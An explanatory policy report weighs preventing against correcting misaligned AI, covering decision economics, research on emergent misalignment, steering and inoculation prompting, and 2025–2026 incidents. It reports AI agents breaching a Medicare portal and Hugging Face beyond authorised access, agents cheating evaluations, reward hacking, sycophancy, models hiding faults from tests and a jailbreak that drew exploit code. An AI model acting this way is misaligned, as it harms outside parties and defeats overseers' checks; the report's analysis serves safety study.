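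The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls this "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose a new model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. It would bring $10 billion in benefits if it is safe and cause $50 billion of permanent harm if it isn't. Waiting a year would reduce the benefits by $1 billion.

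| Situation | Expected value of releasing now | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent, and the year reveals whether the model is safe | $4 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Harm is permanent, but the year reveals nothing | $4 billion | $3.1 billion |
| The developer can correct any harm, at a total cost of $2 billion | $8.8 billion | $8.1 billion |

Releasing now looks worthwhile in every row, but waiting is better only in the first. In that row, a year of waiting that reveals the answer is worth $5 billion more than a year that doesn't. If nobody studies the model during the pause, waiting only delays the release.

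Irreversibility can also count against prevention because, as the OECD notes, the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. If a policy delays a useful medical system by a year, the system's later arrival can't help patients who died for lack of it. A government may also find a licensing agency hard to close, even after learning that the danger was small.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the idea to a technology that spreads across an economy. In the paper's model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Society doesn't know at the start whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. The paper gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even once it was clear that they harmed learning.

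A sector should switch only when its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss depends on the current risk of a disaster, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the damage if it can't. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so the best plan is to start with the least dangerous sectors and move faster later.

In an example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, disaster arrives after 20 years on average, causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half the sectors using the technology unable to stop. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower the 20 percent chance to about 8 percent, and 40 years would lower it to about 3 percent. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring the technology to every sector if it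 improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

In the model, faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a fast-improving technology also becomes dangerous faster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, and a short delay now reduces those only slightly. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output the technology produces, and faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner.

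In the model, private companies adopt the technology too fast because they count only their own share of the damage. A tax on use could correct this if the government set a different rate for each sector. A cruder alternative is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, and allow it elsewhere.

The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on chosen values and aren't forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people more or create more risk. For misaligned systems, the model's treatment of years without a disaster is just as questionable. Ten such years are reassuring if the technology stays basically the same, but they are much weaker evidence about the safety of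 a new AI system that can do things none of its predecessors could.

### One chance to get it right

That last problem is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching early versions fail, and developers can do the same with AI systems too weak to escape their control. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first attempt with a system able to overpower humanity must succeed, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

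In the cost test, they put *s* close to one for such a system and *L* at the lives of everyone on Earth. They also think *p* is very high, because current training methods give developers little control over the goals a system ends up with. With those values, the right side of the formula exceeds almost any cost a preventive measure could have.

But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't support testing before release, because they expect *e* to be very low. A system might pass every test while it was weak, or while it could tell it was being tested, and then behave differently once it had real opportunities. They therefore want governments to agree on an international halt to building more powerful systems. A halt would block beneficial systems as well as harmful ones, so *C* would include all the benefits that the banned systems could have brought.

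Critics can reject the idea of a single decisive attempt. If AI systems improve gradually, developers may get many attempts with systems that can do some damage but not take over, and they could learn from each. The AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026 gave developers a warning they could learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that fixing a system too weak to win a conflict with people doesn't show that the same fix would work on one strong enough to win. The disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, so repeated success with weaker systems can't settle it.

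There is a case for requiring approval before release that doesn't depend on the risk of human extinction. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Senator Cantwell's plan for audits before release has a similar purpose.

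Supporters of such plans need only claim that some faults become much harder to correct after release. The clearest case is a model whose weights are posted for anyone to download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. Inspectors could recover bottles of sulfanilamide, but a downloaded file can be on thousands of private computers by the next day. For a dangerous model of this kind, *s* may be high even if the model has no aims of its own and *L* is far short of human extinction.

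A check at public release would still miss harm that occurs earlier, as in the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. To prevent such an incident, a rule would have to apply before a developer gives a model tools and internet access inside the company. A regulator would also have to see systems that developers usually keep secret. These requirements could reduce *D* and *s*, but they would raise *C*, because developers run many more models internally than they release.

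### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the general argument against prevention in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which tries to stop dangers before they occur, with resilience, the ability to cope with them once they appear. His first example was jogging. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run, but regular exercise lowers it overall. A rule that banned anything with a known danger would ban jogging and leave people less safe.

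Wildavsky thought that many technologies, like jogging, make people safer in some ways and less safe in others. If regulators demand proof of safety before any trial, people never discover the benefits or learn from small mistakes. Money spent on a predicted danger can't be spent on an unpredicted one, and he expected unpredicted dangers to be common.

Wildavsky's argument mainly disputes *C* and *e*. The cost of prevention includes lives that a delayed technology would have saved, which no one can count because the technology wasn't there to save them. A check catches only what regulators thought to look for. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people understood a danger well and knew how to prevent it, so his argument is weakest against a narrow test for a known fault. It also holds only if the errors are small enough to survive. People can learn from trial and error with a new ladder,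 but a society may not survive to learn from a trial that could destroy it. The formula accounts for that difference in *s* × *L*.

OpenAI applied a similar argument to its own products in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). It said it had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, but that no laboratory could predict every way people would use or abuse a system. It therefore favoured releasing models in stages, to growing numbers of people, and fixing problems as they appeared. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasted this approach with OpenAI's caution in 2019, when it held back the full GPT-2 model for months. The company had since come to see very capable AI as arriving in a series of steps rather than one sudden jump, and it expected to learn from each system how to make the next one safer.

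On this view, *e* is low for laboratory tests and rises with real use. Small steps also keep *D* and *s* low, because each model differs only slightly from one the company already understands. The argument contradicts Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that use doesn't affect learning. If people discover dangers mainly by using a system, waiting reveals little, and the example about releasing a model now or in a year moves from the first row of its table to the second.

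But staged release works only if faults show up while they are still small. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations would be almost invisible in a trial with a thousand users, and a system that hid its aims might show no faults at any stage. OpenAI also earns money from releasing models and doesn't bear all the harm if one fails, so it has reason to overrate the benefits of release relative to the dangers. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) acknowledged part of this, saying that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift and that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly.

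The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on the world into which companies release AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and that governments should prepare for many possible harms instead of relying on one forecast. They define resilience as action taken before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. A hospital that keeps paper records and offline backups can continue working after an attack, whichever model was involved. Better incident reporting and faster repair of vulnerable software help in the same way.

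Such measures reduce *D*, *s* and *L* without changing *e* or *p*. They also protect people against systems that pass a safety test and are then misused, or that come from a country without such a test. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that *L* would be catastrophic, because companies have reasons not to give an unproven system control over anything important, and can limit its permissions and monitor what it does. They expect strict limits on who may build AI to make matters worse by leaving society dependent on a few suppliers, so that one fault could affect everyone.

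The Hugging Face breach counts against the part of this argument that relies on slow adoption. No customer had yet adopted the model, so the pace at which businesses take up AI offered no protection. The breach supports the rest of the argument better, because a victim with good defences would suffer less from such a breach regardless of what went wrong in the developer's tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. That objection would also apply to *s* when *L* is very large. If a government values the loss at $1,000 trillion and the rest of the example stays the same, a failure rate of one in 2.4 million would justify the $20 million check, and nobody could distinguish that rate from zero by experience. The same uncertainty makes relying on correction hard to defend. Even with the original loss of $100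 billion, a government would need about 720 successful corrections in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that *s* was below the break-even rate of 0.42 percent, and all 720 systems would have to resemble the ones that developers build next.

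## How well misaligned AI systems have been corrected

The evidence on correcting misaligned AI systems comes from experiments in which researchers made models misaligned on purpose and tried to undo it, and from a few incidents since 2025 in which companies dealt with misbehaving models. No AI developer has a record of hundreds of similar repairs from which to estimate how often they fail.

The experiments compare preventing misalignment, by changing how a model is trained, with repairing a model that is already misaligned. A developer can use the same repair methods before or after deployment.

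### Repairing a model that researchers had spoiled

Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery that started this research. After Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow fault in the training data produces broad misbehaviour.

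Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the misalignment they studied was easy to reverse. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers to a set of test prompts counted as misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, both far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the misalignment.

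The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps of retraining. The model retrained on good health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to have stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects without fully removing it. Wang and colleagues caution that light retraining may not work on other kinds of misalignment. They had also caused this misalignment themselves, so they knew exactly what had gone wrong.

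Another way to repair a model is to intervene while it runs. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in these numbers correspond to traits such as sarcasm. Wang and colleagues found a pattern they named the "toxic persona" that was active in all the emergently misaligned models they examined. Pushing the activations away from this pattern, a technique called steering, reduced the misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four models whose weights anyone can download. Steering a single pattern returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misbehaviour. Steering in the other direction made well-behaved models misbehave, at rates of up to 62 percent.

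Steering of this kind leaves the model's weights as they were, so it works only while whoever runs the model keeps applying it.

### Changing the training instead

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested five ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They fine-tuned open models on flawed code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked the models general questions.

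One of the five methods, preventive steering, comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. The researcher first has the model answer the same questions under an instruction to be evil and under an instruction to be helpful. The "evil vector" *e* is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. During training, the researcher replaces the model's activations *h* with

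*h* + *α* × *e*

where *α* sets the strength of the push. This sounds perverse, since it makes the model act worse during training. But because the push already supplies the evil trait, the training has less reason to build that trait into the weights. The researcher removes the push when training ends.

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea in words. It adds an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the training examples, so that the model learns to misbehave only when told to. A third method penalises the model for drifting away from its original answers, and a fourth mixes in ordinary, harmless examples. The fifth, which penalises changes in the activations, had almost no effect.

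Kaczér and colleagues also checked whether each method interfered with useful learning. They trained a smaller model on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of showing it examples to copy. The model scored 66 percent before this training. The reductions in the table are averages over the four kinds of bad data.

| Change to training | Reduction in misaligned answers | Maths score after reinforcement learning |
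|---|---|---|
| None | None | 91% |
| Preventive steering | 97% | 38% |
| Penalty for drifting from original answers | 92% | 88% |
| Mixing in harmless examples (5%) | 87% | 91% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 91% |

Preventive steering prevented misalignment best, but it also kept the model from improving at maths. Even at one-fifth of the strength, it left the maths score at 66 percent, no better than before training. The penalty for drifting did little harm in this test, but it stopped a model from learning arithmetic in which symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings. Mixing in harmless examples had the fewest drawbacks, though it made some answers incoherent. When Kaczér and colleagues chose the examples that best separated well-behaved models from misaligned ones, the reduction in misalignment rose to 94 percent and the incoherence fell.

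Kaczér and colleagues argue that preventing misalignment compares well with repairing it, because their best methods removed about 95 percent of the misalignment, while Wang and colleagues removed about 85 percent by steering afterwards. But the two teams used different models and tests, and most of the figures from Kaczér and colleagues come from a single training run. The comparison also leaves out retraining, which worked better than steering and nearly eliminated misaligned answers.

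*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using the same steering patterns during and after training. It covers sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Training on bad examples gave three models scores of 89 to 100 percent for these traits. With the strongest steering during training, the scores still ranged from 28 to 95 percent. Steering after training, while the models ran, brought every score below 6 percent. But this was a much easier test, because it used the original models, which had not been trained on the bad examples and started at 4 to 34 percent.

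Preventive steering did little harm to general ability in these tests. Scores on a broad knowledge exam varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength of the steering changed. The method's inventors had recommended it for this reason, but Tang and colleagues also found side effects that a developer would miss by testing only for general ability and the original fault. Steering against hallucination made the models much better at refusing harmful requests. On one model, attacks designed to get past its refusals succeeded 72 percent of the time without the steering and 4 percent with it. Steering against sycophancy raised the attacks' success rate on another model from 8 to 12 percent.

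Methods for preventing misalignment can also stop working during the training they are meant to protect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two published attempts to penalise the internal patterns linked to misalignment. One stopped working when the model was trained on the same data a second time. The other failed because training rebuilt the trait from different patterns. A stricter method, which removed the patterns entirely, still worked after a second pass through the data.

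### Faults that standard tests miss

More seriously, a model can pass the tests after a repair and still be misaligned in situations they don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues showed this for repairs and for changes to training. They asked fine-tuned models the usual test questions, then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer like code.

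| What the researchers did | Misaligned answers to standard questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 25% |
| Trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code labelled as teaching material | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the first row, the harmless examples hid the misalignment without removing it. Even when only 20 percent of the examples were insecure code, 22 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when the cue was present. Training on harmless examples afterwards worked far better, but it used many more of them, so the table doesn't prove that the order matters.

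After repair, 0.41 percent of answers were still misaligned, or about ten in 2,400. At that rate, a million such conversations would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers. Real users would see fewer, because the test questions were chosen to draw out bad behaviour and few people ask for answers in that format. But a safety team that asked a few hundred questions might see no misaligned answers.

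Inoculation prompting left similar gaps. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), an early paper on the method, reports that the unwanted trait rarely appeared by default but was easy to bring out with an instruction such as "You are evil". Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions could do the same. They trained GPT-4.1 on details from Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. Most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when they had no instruction. They nearly always did when given the training instruction again, and sometimes did even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

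These experiments use small sets of artificial data, but Anthropic found a related problem in training closer to the kind it uses for its products. In November 2025 its researchers published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. A model that learned to do this became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues recount that after ordinary safety training, the model was still misaligned in some contexts. The misalignment fell substantially with inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that such exploits were allowed.

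That result favours changing the training over repairing the model later, but it doesn't rule out misalignment that the changed prompt left hidden. Dubiński and colleagues tested conditions closer to Anthropic's, in which models learned from their own answers. For GPT-4.1, this removed the misalignment that harmless instructions had brought out. Given the original training instruction, the model still produced misaligned answers 12 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when it had learned from another model's answers.

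*Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that safety training failed to remove a fault that researchers had planted in a model to appear only when a prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later team could detect the trigger almost perfectly from the model's activations.

Examining a model's internal activity may reveal faults that test questions miss. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad training examples into a larger set of good ones, activity in the "toxic persona" pattern rose once 5 percent of the examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. However, they already knew which misbehaviour to look for, and they call theirs a relatively straightforward case. A regulator that requires developers to retest repaired models could at least insist on prompts that resemble the conditions in which the fault first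 appeared.

### Repair by other AI systems

AI systems can now do much of the work of correcting known, measurable faults in other AI models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each test took about half an hour on one processor, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

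For every fault, the best method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected ideas for fixing seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

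Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960 at the study's rate of $4 per agent per hour, not counting the cost of the processors. But even the best methods didn't always remove most of a fault. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

In a test closer to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and about 50 attempts, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent. The result needs an independent check because two of the three researchers list an affiliation with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit score.

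The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, according to the monitoring system, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. The monitor was itself an AI system, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Cheap repair makes it more attractive to correct faults after deployment, but it also makes it cheaper to fix them beforehand. Its main limitation is that somebody must first notice the fault and find a way to measure it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to check. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems spot, and developers would wrongly believe they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose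 faults with established tests partly to avoid this problem. They didn't check whether their repairs would last through extensive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### How long correction has taken in practice

Experiments start with a fault the researchers already know about, but in practice developers first have to discover a fault and tell the people affected. The table counts days from when the fault or breach began, or from the model's release in the case of Claude Fable 5.

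| Case | Noticed | Disclosed | Repaired or contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | 2 days | 4 days | Withdrawal began after 3 days and took about one |
| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | By day 54 | 83 days to the agency, 97 to the public | Portal offline after 88 days |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | By day 5 by Hugging Face, 9 days by OpenAI | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI | OpenAI began containment after 9 days |
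| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | By day 3 | 3 days | Suspended after 3 days, back after 22 |

In the simplest case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, and it began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account, explains that some expert testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off. The company released it anyway because its standard tests and trials with users looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI corrected the fault quickly because millions of people could see it and the company had an earlier version to restore. A developer whose earlier versions had the same fault would need a different remedy.

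Correction took much longer after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the access to June 19, Australian time, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, but the company didn't tell the agency that runs Medicare until September 10.

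OpenAI emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice the message. Staff confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it four days later. OpenAI said it had spent its own delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to warn people even when its information was incomplete.

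Closing the portal protected the data but did not change the model. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government planned to move the data to a better-protected website. The move would also help protect the data from other intruders, but the same agent could still misbehave elsewhere. Repairing the model requires finding out why it ignored the portal's refusals and changing how it responds to such refusals.

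The Hugging Face breach came to light sooner because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face made the July 11–13 attack public on July 16. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. OpenAI then searched more widely for misbehaviour by its models and found the Medicare incident from the month before.

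Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records, using its own AI models for much of the reading. One day of that search cost roughly 500 times as much as it would cost to run the automated researchers on one fault for two days. Judging by these figures, finding misbehaviour may cost far more than training against it, though the two tasks are very different.

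The table can include only incidents that somebody found. If an agent gained access to a system without leaving obvious damage, and the company never searched its records, the incident would be missing from the table. The average time to detection for known cases therefore makes correction look faster than it is. Stopping an incident also does not show that the developer has fixed the fault that caused it.

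### Why officials suspended Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a company can withdraw a model, but it was a response to the risk of misuse, not to misalignment. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a weakness. Nobody had reported the model pursuing aims of its own.

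On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

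Anthropic also says several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same weaknesses. If so, the suspension kept users from using Fable 5 for 19 days but did little to hinder attackers. The company has an interest in that conclusion, though it says Commerce Department researchers who tested the safeguards found them extremely strong. The new classifier could be ready within weeks because it only had to recognise one known technique. Training a classifier to recognise a misaligned system's behaviour would be harder if nobody knew what that behaviour would look like.

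### Harm during testing

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is evidence that testing can catch a serious fault in a leading model before release.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't make testing it safe. Like the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare incident began in an internal test, and the agent lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI's public models normally have. Developers have good reasons to test a model with some safeguards removed, since safeguards can hide what the model would do if they failed. But if such a model can reach the internet, the test also puts people outside the company at risk.

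A rule that required approval only before release would have prevented neither incident. Limits on the tests, such as cutting off internet access or having someone watch the agents work, might have prevented them, but such limits could also make a test less realistic. A model that behaved well without internet access might behave differently with it. A regulator would have to weigh the danger of running a realistic test against the danger of releasing a model without one.

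The incidents also show that correction begins before deployment. OpenAI had to contain agents, search old records and warn outsiders about systems it had never released. A law that made developers report incidents only for released products would have left Australia relying on OpenAI to disclose these incidents voluntarily. The government is considering making it mandatory to report security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement.

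### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, and Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, because people used both through the companies' own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a repaired version but can't make anyone switch to it. It also can't enforce steering or classifiers, because these are added to the software that runs the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

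Publishing a model also makes it easier to repair, because outsiders can examine it and release a fix without waiting for its developer. The automated researchers in the main experiments by Chen and colleagues worked on open models, and so did Vetter and colleagues. A published fix helps careful users, such as a hospital that wants a safer version, but it doesn't stop people from using the faulty version if they prefer it or don't know about the fault.

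A developer may have to do more than make a model behave well before publishing it. Kaczér and colleagues designed their measures for companies that let customers fine-tune models on the company's servers. Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it without those measures. A few thousand bad examples were enough to misalign the models in these experiments, and Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that a small amount of unprotected training can bring misalignment back even after a penalty has suppressed it. An approval test on the published model would therefore reveal little about versions that other people train from it. To account for those versions, a regulator would have to test how much retraining it takes to undo the model's safeguards, and decide before publication whether that is enough.
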